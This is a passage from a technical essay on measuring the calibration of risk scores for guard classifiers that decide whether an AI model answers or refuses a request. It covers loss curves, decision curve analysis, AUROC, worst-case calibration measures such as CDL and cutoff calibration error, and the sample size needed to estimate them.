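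Score A has the lower loss at thresholds between 0.01 and 0.12, the two scores have the same loss from there to 0.80, and score B has the lower loss above 0.80. The homework helper should choose A. The security firm, at 0.9, should choose B, which reduces its loss from 52.2 to 32.2. The chatbot, at 0.2, can use either. The Brier scores differ by only 1.5% and are little help to any of these users in choosing.

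The curves cross because each classifier has information that the other lacks. Ehm and colleagues cite a result by Holzmann and Eulert (2014) for the simpler case in which one forecaster knows everything that the other knows. If both make ideal use of their information, the better-informed forecaster dominates. A classifier that could make both distinctions would have a loss of 113.9 at t = 0.05 and 48.3 at t = 0.85, and would dominate both A and B. An operator with access to both classifiers should therefore consider combining them before choosing between them.

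### Decision curves in medicine

Medical researchers have a closely related plot. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin proposed plotting a model's net benefit against the threshold at which a patient would choose treatment:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

For a refusal gate, TP is the number of harmful requests that it refuses, FP is the number of false refusals and n is the number of all requests. The share of requests that are misses is the base rate minus TP/n. Substituting this into the threshold loss gives

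loss per case = (1 − t) × (base rate − net benefit)

At any one threshold, the classifier with the lower loss has the higher net benefit. At the homework helper's threshold of 0.05, t/(1 − t) is 1/19, so the recalibrated score has a net benefit of 0.0432 − 0.0568/19 = 0.0402, compared with 0.0358 for the original score.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain that the unit of net benefit is true positives. A net benefit of 0.0402 is equivalent to stopping 402 harmful requests per 10,000 with no false refusals. When the usual practice is to treat everyone, they recommend expressing the result as unnecessary treatments avoided. Refusing everything has a net benefit of 0.0023 at t = 0.05, and (0.0402 − 0.0023) × 19 = 0.72, so the recalibrated score's advantage over refusing everything is equivalent to 7,200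 fewer false refusals per 10,000 requests, with no additional misses.

Their main advice is that investigators should agree on a reasonable range of thresholds by weighing the harms, and only then check whether the model has the highest net benefit across that range. They call choosing the threshold from the curve "a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding". They illustrate this with a hypothetical model for deciding who needs a prostate biopsy. The model does better than giving everyone a biopsy, except at thresholds below 2% or 3%. They end the plot at 20% because they consider it unreasonable to demand a higher risk of serious cancer before accepting a biopsy.

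*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors from several countries suggested thresholds between 5% and 40% for choosing more extensive surgery. Among 894 women, using the model was better at every threshold in this range than giving everyone or no one the more extensive surgery, even though there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

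A miscalibrated model can therefore still be useful, but is not always. Vickers and colleagues mention a biopsy model that underestimated cancer risk so much that performing a biopsy on every man with a raised test result had a higher net benefit than using the model. An operator should check a guard model in the same way, because a poor score can be worse than no classifier.

ADNEX also shows why the measure, as well as the threshold, must reflect how bad each error is. Van Calster and colleagues evaluated the model at a threshold of 10%, at which a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as unnecessary surgery. Recalibrating the model improved all the strictly proper measures but worsened accuracy and the F1 score at this threshold. Accuracy fell because it counts both errors equally, and the recalibrated model missed fewer cancers but led to more unnecessary operations.

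### One threshold, the full range or something in between

When someone wants a single number instead of a curve, an evaluator can report the loss at one threshold, the average loss over all thresholds, or the average over a limited range. The average over all thresholds is half the Brier score.

Assel and colleagues object that the Brier score depends on how common a disease is, so it can favour the wrong test for a disease that is rare but dangerous to miss. Suppose that cancer has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of patients, and that removing the nodes is fairly safe but missing the cancer is dangerous. A sensitive test detects 95% of the cases and gives a false alarm for 50% of the other patients. A specific test detects 50% of the cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of the others. At a threshold of 5%, the sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.1689, compared with 0.0979 for the specific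 test and 0.1579 for operating on everyone. Yet if the results count as probabilities of 0 and 1, the specific test has a much better Brier score, at 0.14 against 0.41.

Loss curves explain the reversal. These tests give the same verdict at every threshold, so each curve is a single straight line:

sensitive test: 0.01 + 0.39t

specific test: 0.10 − 0.06t

The lines cross at t = 0.2. The sensitive test is better at every threshold below that, including those that suit the clinical problem, but the Brier score also counts the 80% of thresholds above 0.2. Flores and colleagues interpret the objection as a complaint about averaging over thresholds that no doctor would use.

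Assel and colleagues prefer net benefit at a few relevant thresholds, and their table gives it at 5%, 10% and 20%. They object to the Brier score only for clinical recommendations, and say they have used it themselves in the early stages of building models. They acknowledge that a version with different penalties for the two kinds of error might work well, although they knew of no one who had used one in practice.

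Flores and colleagues have since developed a version that averages only over thresholds from a to b. It doesn't require drawing the curve. The evaluator first clips the scores to the range, so that any score below a becomes a and any score above b becomes b. The outcomes, 0 and 1, likewise become a and b. If B is the average squared difference from the true outcome, and the factor of 2 that is missing from their printed formula is restored, then

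average loss = [B(clipped scores) − B(clipped outcomes)] / (2(b − a))

In the three-group example, take a = 0.02 and b = 0.12. Clipping changes the original scores to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.12. Over the 10,000 requests, the squared differences add up to 438.72 for the clipped scores and 408.03 for the clipped outcomes. The average loss is therefore (438.72 − 408.03)/0.2, or about 153.5. The same calculation gives 123.5 for the recalibrated score, so recalibration reduces the loss by 19.5%.

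The reduction from recalibration depends heavily on the range of thresholds. It is 27% at the helper's own threshold and 3% over the full range. The range from 0.02 to 0.12 gives a large effect because that is where the faulty score does damage. Over the range from 0.05 to 0.40 that the doctors suggested for ovarian tumours, the reduction would be only 3.1%. An evaluator who chose the range after seeing the curves could make recalibration look valuable or nearly pointless.

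Flores and colleagues expect practitioners to set the bounds using the same clinical reasoning as in decision curve analysis. They use the curve to check whether small changes to the bounds would alter the ranking. Their Python package, briertools, computes bounded versions of the Brier score and log loss and draws the curves.

When they repeated the comparisons by Assel and colleagues, the bounded Brier score ranked the options much as net benefit at 5% did. Between thresholds of 5% and 20%, the average loss is 0.059 with the sensitive lymph-node test and 0.093 with the specific one. Both groups judge classifiers only at plausible thresholds and differ mainly over whether to average the results. An average can hide a point within the range where the curves cross. Vickers and colleagues would report such a crossing as a sign that the model's benefit is unproven or limited to users with certain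 preferences.

Averaging net benefit instead of loss creates another problem. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which evaluates screening for opioid misuse, adds up net benefit over a range of thresholds and plots the curve from 0.05 to 0.50. Flores and colleagues argue that such a sum has no clear interpretation. Net benefit equals the base rate minus loss/(1 − t), so the same loss lowers net benefit almost twice as much at t = 0.50 as at t = 0.05.

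An operator who knows the threshold needs only the loss at that threshold, but a company that supplies scores to many operators has good reason to publish the whole curve and mark the plausible range in advance. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* follows this approach. It plots net benefit at thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 but specifies beforehand that only the results from 0.05 to 0.30 count towards its conclusions.

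### What AUROC averages over

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. In the three-group example, the AUROC is 0.903 both before and after recalibration, so it does not measure the fault that causes 27% of the homework helper's loss.

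For a calibrated score, AUROC is also an average of losses in disguise. Flores and colleagues give the formula, which they credit to Hand (2009). With L(t) as the loss per request at threshold t,

AUROC = 1 − (average of L(p) over all requests) / (2 × base rate × (1 − base rate))

AUROC can be computed from an average loss in which each request contributes the loss of a user whose threshold equals that request's score. With score A, 90% of the weight falls on a threshold of 0.01, 6% on 0.12 and 4% on 0.90. The average loss is 0.00962. Dividing it by 2 × 0.0522 × 0.9478 = 0.0989 gives 0.097, and subtracting that from 1 gives an AUROC of 0.903. With score B, 96% of the weight falls on a threshold of 0.0169 and 2% each on 0.8 and 1.0, and the AUROC is 0.844.

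AUROC thus evaluates the two classifiers at different thresholds, and neither set of thresholds is based on how much each kind of error would harm a user. Score A has a clearly higher AUROC, although the security firm would lose much less with score B. Hand objects that the model's own scores determine how much each kind of error matters, and Flores and colleagues repeat this objection.

Van Calster and colleagues defend AUROC as a measure of ranking alone. They reject the common claim that it is misleading when the outcome is rare, and recommend reporting it alongside a calibration plot, a decision curve and a plot of the scores for each outcome. But they add that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. Flores and colleagues think AUROC can be useful when decisions compete for a limited resource. If reviewers can examine only a certain number of flagged requests, and that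 number varies, the order of the scores matters more than their values.

### The costs implied by a false-positive budget

Some operators set a limit on the false-positive rate instead of weighing the harm of false positives against that of false negatives, and some tests of guard models report recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. Such a limit still implies a judgment about the relative harm of the two errors, although the operator may never have considered it.

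With 9,478 harmless requests in the example, a 1% budget allows 94 false refusals. Refusing the 400 riskiest requests uses 40 of them. Refusing the middle group as well would bring the total to 568, so the gate has to answer those requests. Answering them is right only if the threshold t is above the group's true rate of harm, 0.12. At t = 0.12, a miss is 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3, times as bad as a false refusal, so the 1% budget makes sense only for operators who consider a miss less bad than that. The homework helper, whose ratio is 19, would need a budget of 6%.

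The costs implied by a fixed budget also change with the traffic, and the budget can become more permissive as the danger increases. Suppose that attackers discover the classifier's weakness and half of the 600 requests in the middle group are now harmful. Refusing the group would still bring false refusals to 340, and the budget allows only 92, so the gate would go on answering these requests. That is now justified only if a miss is no worse than a false refusal.

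Van Calster and colleagues make the same criticism of minimum requirements for sensitivity, the medical term for recall. If a model must find at least 90% of cancers, the threshold that achieves this depends on how common the disease is and how well the model separates patients who have it from those who don't. They conclude that such limits have no basis in decision theory. A limit is easier to justify when it reflects a real shortage, such as a support team that can handle only 94 appeals. Even then, the operator can use the loss curve to work out how much the shortage adds to the loss. For the homework helper, answering the middle group adds 42.0, as much as 840 false refusals, which may justify hiring more staff.

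## Summarising the loss for users whose thresholds are unknown

A company that supplies a risk score to many developers usually doesn't know their thresholds. Averaging over thresholds gives it a single number for comparing versions of a classifier, but can hide one user's loss. Several research groups have therefore proposed measures of the worst case, which is the most that any user could lose by trusting the score. These measures differ mainly in whether a user who stops trusting the score is assumed to ignore it, recalibrate it or just move the cutoff.

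### Gates with more than two actions

A worst case should include gates that do more than answer or refuse. Suppose an operator can also answer in part or send the request to a weaker model, with these costs:

| Action | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in full | 0 | 1 | Below 0.05 |
| Answer in part | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Send to a weaker model | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
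| Refuse | 0.20 | 0 | Above 0.30 |

This gate is equivalent to three ordinary gates with thresholds of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. If L(t) is the threshold loss on a request, the operator's cost is

0.4 L(0.05) + 0.3 L(0.10) + 0.5 L(0.30)

For example, the loss for refusing a harmless request is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20. The weights come from a graph of the lowest expected loss against p, which consists of straight lines with slopes of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. Each weight is the drop in slope at a threshold.

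In the three-group example, this operator answers the 600 requests in the middle group in full, with a loss of 72. After recalibration raises their score to 0.12, the operator sends them to the weaker model, and the loss falls to 528 × 0.05 + 72 × 0.35 = 51.6. The difference of 20.4 is the weighted sum of the excess losses at the three thresholds, 0.4 × 42 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.5 × 0.

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) prove in *U-Calibration* that this works for any finite number of actions. They call the loss of a user with one threshold, t, V-shaped because the user's best expected payoff is |p − t|, apart from a linear term that doesn't affect comparisons, and this forms a V with its point at t. Sums of V-shaped losses can approximate any bounded proper scoring rule for a yes/no outcome as closely as desired, so they cover every user with bounded losses.

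The weights also sum to at most 2 if all costs lie between 0 and 1. Refusing a harmless request then costs at most 1, and so does answering a harmful one. The first cost is the sum of each weight times its threshold t, and the second is the sum of each weight times 1 − t, so the two costs add up to the sum of the weights. A user's excess loss is therefore at most twice the highest point on the curve of excess threshold loss, however many actions they have.

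### Comparing the score with the base rate

Kleinberg and colleagues define a user's regret as the loss from trusting the score minus the loss from acting on the base rate in every case. U-calibration error is the largest regret of any user with bounded payoffs, which they let range from −1 to 1. They add up the regret over all cases, but dividing by the number of cases gives an average that is easier to compare with other measures.

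The measure was introduced after a counterexample showed that a good Brier score can leave some users unprotected. In the counterexample, half of all events happen, and the forecaster always predicts 0 or 1. The forecaster is right 80% of the time, both when the event happens and when it doesn't. The average Brier score is 0.20, which beats the 0.25 from always predicting the base rate of 0.5.

Suppose the events are harmful requests and a gate has a threshold of 0.1. If the gate uses the base rate, it refuses everything, and its average loss is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If it uses the forecasts, it wrongly refuses 10% of requests and wrongly accepts another 10%, so its average loss is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.10. The operator would therefore lose half as much by using the base rate instead of the forecasts. Replacing the Brier score with another bounded proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem,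 because for any such rule Kleinberg and colleagues construct forecasts that do as well as the base rate under that rule but clearly worse under a second one.

An evaluator can bound the worst case without searching through all possible users, by comparing the loss curve with the base-rate curve and finding where the score does worst relative to it. This works because the limit on the weights keeps the largest regret overall to at most twice the largest regret under a V-shaped loss.

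In the three-group example, the score does no worse than the base rate at any threshold, so its U-calibration error is zero. Yet the homework helper could avoid 27% of its loss. The measure shows only whether some user would be better off without the classifier. The biopsy model that was worse than giving every man a biopsy would fail this test, but many faulty scores would pass.

Hu and Wu (2024) give a more extreme case in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. Half of all events happen, and the forecaster predicts 0.75 for those that do and 0.25 for those that don't. The forecasts separate the two groups perfectly, so no user does worse with them than with the base rate, and U-calibration error is zero. But a gate with a threshold of 0.2 would refuse every request with a score of 0.25, although none of them are harmful.

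### Comparing the score with its recalibrated version

Hu and Wu therefore compare the score with a recalibrated version, which replaces each score with the true rate among the cases that received it. For a given user, they measure how much the average payoff would rise with the recalibrated score. Calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such increase for any user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It is zero only for a perfectly calibrated score, and it is never smaller than U-calibration error on the same scale.

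The paper's main example has two groups of equal size. One has a score of 0.4 and a true rate of 0.2, and the other has a score of 0.6 and a true rate of 0.8. The ECE is 0.2, but a user with a threshold of 0.5 loses nothing, because recalibration leaves each score on the same side of the threshold.

Other users do lose from the faulty score. For a user who can only answer or refuse, the harm is greatest at a threshold of 0.4, where a miss has a loss of 1 and a false refusal has a loss of 2/3. This user refuses requests in the lower group, with an expected loss of 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53 per request, when answering would have an expected loss of 0.2. Since the group is half of all requests, the faulty score raises the average loss by 0.17 per request.

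A third action, such as human review, can make the loss larger. Suppose either error carries a penalty of 1, and a human reviewer can settle any case for a penalty of 0.39. At scores of 0.4 and 0.6, acting without review has an expected penalty of 0.4, so the user sends everything to the reviewer. With the recalibrated scores, the user would answer the lower group and refuse the upper one, for an average penalty of 0.20. The faulty score therefore adds 0.19 per request. As the penalty for review rises towards 0.4, this loss approaches 0.2, which is the CDL.

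CDL equals ECE in this example, but in general Hu and Wu prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

The upper bound holds because no single threshold has an excess loss above ECE and the weights sum to at most 2. The lower bound comes from treating the Brier score as the loss of one particular user. Recalibration lowers that loss by the average squared gap between score and true rate, which is at least the square of the average gap.

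The bounds are far apart, and where a risk score's CDL falls between them depends on how the errors are spread. If 100 evenly spaced scores are each given to 1% of requests and are each 0.01 too high, ECE is 0.01. But any one threshold lies between the score and the true rate for only 1% of requests, so the excess loss at that threshold is at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and CDL is at most 0.0002. Hu and Wu use a similar example to show how far ECE can overstate the loss.

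In the three-group example, the whole error falls on one group and the excess loss is greater, reaching 0.006 per request just above t = 0.02, where the loss curve jumps. A miss has a loss of 0.98 at that threshold, and rescaling that loss to 1 gives a CDL of 0.0061. The three-group score has a lower ECE than the score with 100 small errors, but its CDL is at least 30 times as high.

It also shows that the upper bound needs the factor of 2 in some form. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) states the bound as CDL ≤ ECE, but here CDL is 0.0061 and ECE is 0.0060.

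Both worst-case measures came from research on forecasters who predict one event after another while an adversary chooses the outcomes. Over T rounds, no forecaster can guarantee a total calibration error that grows more slowly than T^0.528. Kleinberg and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected U-calibration error grows no faster than √T, and Hu and Wu come within a logarithmic factor of that rate for CDL. A forecaster can therefore limit every user's loss from miscalibration in fewer rounds than it needs to achieve a low ECE.

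### Limiting the recalibration

Full recalibration can be an unrealistic alternative. A real classifier gives nearly every request its own score, so no finite sample is enough to determine the true rate at each score. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, add that full recalibration may produce rules nobody would follow, such as carrying an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

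One response is to choose a measure that small changes in the scores barely affect. Distance to calibration, for example, is the average amount by which the scores would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. Hartline and colleagues show why this does not protect users with thresholds. Suppose the forecast is 50.01% on half of days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. Moving every forecast by 0.01 percentage points, to 50%, would make them perfectly calibrated. But with the original forecasts, someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% makes the wrong choice every day.

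Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error instead. Let p be a request's risk score, and let Y be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. For any interval of scores, we add up Y − p over the requests whose scores lie in it and divide by the total number of requests. Cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute value of this quantity over all intervals.

In the umbrella example it is 0.25, from an interval that contains only one of the two forecasts. In the three-group example it is 0.006, from an interval around 0.02. It stays at 0.006 in the version where only 30 of the 9,000 lowest-scoring requests are harmful, because an interval can include the middle group and leave out the group whose error cancels the middle group's. ECE fell to zero in that version because its fixed bins put the two groups together.

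No monotone recalibration can lower any user's threshold loss by more than twice the cutoff calibration error. A monotone recalibration keeps or reverses the order of the scores, with ties allowed. For a single user, a recalibration that keeps the order has the same effect as moving the cutoff, so this bound is easy to check.

Suppose a user with threshold t lowers the cutoff to c. Only requests with scores p from c up to t change from answered to refused, and each one saves (1 − t)Y − t(1 − Y) = Y − t. Since p is below t, this is less than Y − p, so the average saving is no more than the cutoff calibration error. The same argument works for raising the cutoff. The factor of 2 is needed only for recalibrations that reverse the order of the scores. In the umbrella example, reversing the forecasts would lower the threshold loss from 0.5 to zero, which is almost exactly twice the cutoff error.

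Rossellini and colleagues also tested the measure in 100 simulations. In each, they fitted a simple model to 500 cases whose true risk was a mixture of a straight line and a curve, then measured the avoidable loss at a threshold of 0.35. Models with a low ECE or a low cutoff error had little avoidable loss. Distance from calibration was a poor guide, because some models with a low distance still led to decisions that recalibration would have improved considerably.

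A guarantee about monotone recalibration does not help when the scores rank requests in the wrong order. Suppose the 600 requests in the middle group had a score of 0.005, below the 0.01 of the safest group. The homework helper should still refuse them, but to do so it would have to lower its cutoff and also refuse 9,000 safer requests. This would remove 42 from the loss but add 360. Full recalibration would help this user, but no recalibration that keeps the order would.

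*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) defines a CDL for any class of recalibrations the evaluator chooses, measuring the loss relative to the best recalibration in that class. For the class of recalibrations that keep the scores in the same order, the CDL is at most a constant times the cutoff calibration error and at least a constant times its square. Cutoff error is therefore a reasonable substitute for this CDL, although it can overstate the loss in the same way as ECE.

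They also study a wider class in which the scores at which a user refuses may form up to r separate intervals. With r = 2, the homework helper could refuse at scores of 0.005 and 0.90 but answer at 0.01, and the restricted CDL would include its loss. This version can still be estimated.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that no finite sample is enough to estimate the CDL even when the recalibration is gradual, meaning that it never moves two scores further apart. A tiny movement across a threshold can change the user's action, so even a gradual map can change the action on arbitrarily complicated sets of scores. An evaluator who wants a measurable alternative must limit how often the action changes along the scale, rather than how fast the scores change.

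### Rounding the score before acting

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object that any restricted class of recalibrations is partly arbitrary, and that users cannot easily check whether a score's faults fall within that class. They add that monotone changes leave out systematic overconfidence and underconfidence. This example is weak, because the usual correction for overconfidence is monotone, pulling extreme scores toward the middle without changing their order. Scores in the wrong order, like the 0.005 above, are a better example.

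They keep the full set of alternatives and change the user's behaviour instead. The user rounds the score to a grid and then acts on the rounded value as if it were the true probability. Nearby scores now lead to the same action, so a chance pattern in the last few digits no longer matters. Their measure, soft-binned CDL (SCDL), works in four steps:

1. Choose a number of grid steps m and round each score to a multiple of 1/m, up or down at random, so that the rounded score equals the original on average.
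2. Find the largest excess threshold loss of the rounded scores, leaving out gaps that rounding alone could cause.
3. Take the larger of this loss and 1/m.
4. Repeat for m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and report the smallest result.

The last step balances the large rounding error of a coarse grid against the errors at individual scores that can add to the loss when the grid is fine.

The guarantee bounds swap regret, the most a user could gain by replacing one action with another wherever they took it. If SCDL is α, a user with payoffs between 0 and 1 who rounds to a suitable grid has swap regret of at most 4α. When the best recalibration changed the order of the scores in simulations by Bairaktari and colleagues, cutoff error no longer tracked swap regret, but SCDL still did.

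For a single user, low swap regret guarantees less than low excess loss. In the original three-group example, the homework helper could replace "answer" with "refuse" only on all 9,600 requests it answers at once. That would raise its loss, so its swap regret is zero, even though its total excess loss is 42.0. CDL avoids this problem by taking the worst case over all users, some of whom have an action for every score.

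The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful when harm is rare. In the same example, SCDL is about 0.0056 and the grid has m = 256 steps, so their more precise form of the guarantee, 2 × SCDL + 2/m, allows a swap regret of up to 0.019 per request. That is more than the helper's total loss with the original score, which is 0.0156.

Gopalan and Hu wrote in 2025 that no known measure met all four of their requirements: supporting good decisions, needing little data and computation, changing little when the scores change little, and working for more than two classes. SCDL meets the first three if users are willing to round, but it is defined only for yes/no outcomes.

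### Choosing which users to protect

The largest excess loss over all thresholds may occur at a threshold that no user has. In the three-group example, it occurs just above t = 0.02, where a miss is 49 times as bad as a false refusal. That may be reasonable for questions about biological weapons. But suppose a second classifier scores the first two groups correctly and gives the 400 riskiest requests a score of 0.99, although only 80% are harmful. Its largest excess loss is 0.04 × (0.99 − 0.80) = 0.0076, at a threshold where a false refusal is 99 times as bad as a miss.

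An evaluator who compared worst cases would prefer the first classifier, whose worst-case loss is 0.006. But the second classifier's fault causes no loss for users with thresholds below 0.80, including the homework helper and the chatbot. Only the security firm, whose threshold is 0.9, would be affected, losing 0.004 per request.

The evaluator can instead take the worst case over plausible users only. The definition of CDL that Gopalan and colleagues use allows this, since the evaluator can restrict the losses as well as the recalibrations. For a gate with two actions, this means finding the maximum excess loss between two thresholds a and b. Between 0.05 and 0.40, the maximum is 0.0042 for the first classifier and zero for the second, so the ranking reverses. The bounded Brier score averages over such a range instead of taking the maximum.

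Restricting the worst case to a range of thresholds leaves users outside that range unprotected. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) propose in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that the supplier announce the family of losses it has checked, so that users can see whether their own is included. The objection to the unrestricted worst case seems right for ranking classifiers, because one unusual user can decide the result. The unrestricted worst case is still useful as a warning, because a low value means the loss is low for every user, and a high value is easy to interpret if the supplier also reports the threshold that produced it.

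Zhao and colleagues call their condition decision calibration. It requires the loss predicted from the scores to equal the actual loss for every loss function in the announced family and every decision rule that is best for some loss function in that family. Users whose loss function is in the family can then forecast their loss correctly, and they cannot do better by switching to a rule designed for another loss function in the family.

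For a gate with two actions and a range of thresholds, the condition is that the yes/no version of threshold calibration described earlier holds at every cutoff in the range. The original three-group score fails this condition for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.50 because it predicts too few misses.

The version with errors that cancel passes, although the homework helper still takes the wrong action on the middle group. This is consistent with the second guarantee, because every cutoff from 0.05 to 0.50 answers the same 9,600 requests, so no other rule in the family would do better. When only a few thresholds are plausible, the family can therefore contain too few alternative rules to reveal a fault. For a yes/no gate, the maximum excess loss over the plausible range is a safer summary, because it still compares the scores with full recalibration.

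Zhao and colleagues prove that top-label calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for users who either accept the model's predicted label or say "I don't know", if a wrong label has a loss of 1, a correct label has no loss, and abstaining has a fixed loss. So although top-label calibration can mislead the operator of a harm filter, it may suit a system that declines uncertain answers, provided that all wrong answers are equally bad.

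### Scores for several kinds of harm

Some classifiers give probabilities for more than two classes, such as harmless, cybersecurity and biology, that add up to 1. V-shaped losses are not enough for these classifiers. Kleinberg and colleagues show that predictions can be well calibrated for each class separately while some user still has high regret. V-shaped losses can generate all proper scoring rules for two classes, but no family of losses described by a fixed number of parameters can do this for four or more.

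Full calibration also becomes impractical, because the number of possible probability vectors can grow exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only users with a limited number of actions. Their recalibration algorithm needs an amount of data polynomial in the numbers of actions and classes. In tests on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the algorithm led to better decisions and forecasts of loss than existing methods.

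*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) points out that measuring decision calibration can take time exponential in the number of classes, even for users with only two actions. The paper instead starts from a particular user's payoffs. For each case, it uses the predicted probabilities to compute the payoff the user should expect, and compares this with the payoff the user actually gets. Utility calibration error applies the idea behind cutoff calibration error to the expected payoff. It is the largest total gap between expected and actual payoffs over all intervals of expected payoff, divided by the number of cases. For several users, the evaluator takes the largest error among them.

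In the three-group example, payoff is defined as minus the threshold loss. The homework helper's predicted loss on each request in the middle group is 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019, but its actual average loss is 0.12 × 0.95 = 0.114, a difference of 0.095. The group is 6% of all requests, so the error is 0.06 × 0.095 = 0.0057. For the service with a threshold of 0.5, the same calculation gives 0.003, even though that service takes the right action every time.

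Hegazy and colleagues intend this result, because they want users to be able to tell when their payoff will be poor and do not require the resulting decisions to be optimal. They do prove one guarantee about decisions, for a user who takes an action only when the expected payoff reaches some level. The loss counts each decision that turns out to be wrong given the actual payoff, in proportion to how far that payoff is from the level. No monotone recalibration of the expected payoff can reduce this loss by more than twice the utility calibration error.

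The table lists the measures by what they promise and the alternative that each one assumes.

| Measure | What a low value guarantees | Who is protected | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-calibration error | Little or no regret | All users with bounded payoffs | Acting on the base rate |
| CDL | Little excess loss | All users with bounded payoffs | Full recalibration |
| Cutoff calibration error | Threshold loss close to the best available | All users with a single threshold | Monotone recalibration, including a different cutoff |
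| Restricted CDL | Little avoidable loss | All users with bounded payoffs, or a chosen family | The best recalibration in a chosen class |
| SCDL | Low swap regret | Users with bounded payoffs who round the score first | Swapping one action for another |
| Decision calibration (if it holds exactly) | No regret and a correct forecast of the loss | Users in the announced family | A rule designed for another member of the family |
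| Utility calibration error | A reliable forecast of the payoff | Users whose payoffs the evaluator tested | Monotone recalibration of the expected payoff |

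## Collecting enough of the right data

The loss curves and worst-case measures so far assume that the true rate of harm at each score is known. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate it from a sample of requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The number of labels needed depends on the quantity being estimated, and no number is enough to estimate ECE on a continuous score. The sample also has to resemble real traffic, because collecting more labels doesn't correct the error that comes from sampling the wrong requests.

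### Why estimates of ECE depend on the bins

Suppose 1,000 labelled requests all have scores very close to 0.1, and the score is perfectly calibrated, so the true ECE is zero. The evaluator sorts the requests by score, divides them into bins of equal size and compares each bin's average score with its observed rate. By chance, some observed rates are too high and others too low. These errors don't cancel, because ECE uses the absolute size of each gap.

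| Bins | Requests per bin | Expected estimate of ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.024 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.18 |

Even the smallest estimate is above 0.006, the ECE of the faulty score in the three-group example. Using fewer bins reduces this bias but lets more real errors cancel out within a bin.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that the overestimate can differ between models, so it can also distort comparisons. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), tests that use the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

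The bias is easier to remove from squared ECE, the average squared gap between score and true rate. In a bin of n cases with true rate r, chance adds r(1 − r)/n to the expected squared gap, and the evaluator can estimate this amount and subtract it. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses a corrected estimate of this kind. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows that without the correction, the bias can be as large as the number of bins divided by the number of cases, up to a constant. For a calibrated score spread evenly from 0 to 1, with one bin for every 20 cases, the bias is about 1/120 at any sample size, which is equivalent to a typical gap of 0.09.

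Even with a correction for chance, the ECE cannot always be estimated from a sample. Suppose two classifiers give every request a different score close to 0.1. With the first, each request has a 10% chance of being harmful, so the score is calibrated. With the second, a tenth of the possible scores, scattered along the scale without any pattern, always belong to harmful requests, and the rest never do. The ECE is zero for the first classifier and 0.18 for the second. But because no score occurs twice in a sample, the data look the same for both classifiers, with about a tenth of the scores labeled harmful.

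Any estimator will therefore give the same answer for both classifiers on average, and be badly wrong about at least one. Chatterjee and Barber state formally that if the scores can take any value in a range around c, every estimator of squared ECE has an average error of at least c(1 − c)/2 for some distribution, whatever the sample size. For c = 0.1 this bound is 0.045, half the difference in squared ECE between the two classifiers.

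Replacing the bins with a fitted model does not avoid the problem. *V-ECE* trains a classifier to predict whether the true rate lies above or below each score. This is easier than estimating the rate itself, but the calibration error estimate is wrong wherever the classifier picks the wrong side.

### Measures that a sample can estimate

Rossellini and colleagues call a measure testable if an evaluator can estimate it reliably from a finite sample without assumptions about the data, and actionable if a low value guarantees good decisions. ECE is actionable but not testable when scores are continuous, and distance to calibration is only testable. Cutoff calibration error is the largest average of outcome minus score over any interval of scores. It is testable, and also actionable if the only alternatives to the original score are monotone recalibrations of it.

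Averages over intervals are easier to estimate because each one pools many requests. The two classifiers above have the same interval averages, all zero, so the evaluator doesn't need to tell them apart. Searching for the worst interval adds little error, since n requests sorted by score form only n(n + 1)/2 intervals. Computing ECE, by contrast, in effect means choosing the direction of the gap separately at every score. With n different scores there are 2ⁿ ways to do that, enough to fit any chance pattern.

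Rossellini and colleagues prove that, for a sample of n cases, the estimated cutoff error is within 22.4/√n of the true value with at least 95% probability. This bound is very cautious, and would require about five million cases to guarantee an estimate within 0.01 of the true value. In simulations by Bairaktari and colleagues with 1,000 cases, the standard deviation of the estimate was only 0.012 to 0.016.

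ECE becomes testable when the score takes only a few values, because each value has many labels. A supplier who wants to guarantee a low ECE should therefore publish rounded scores.

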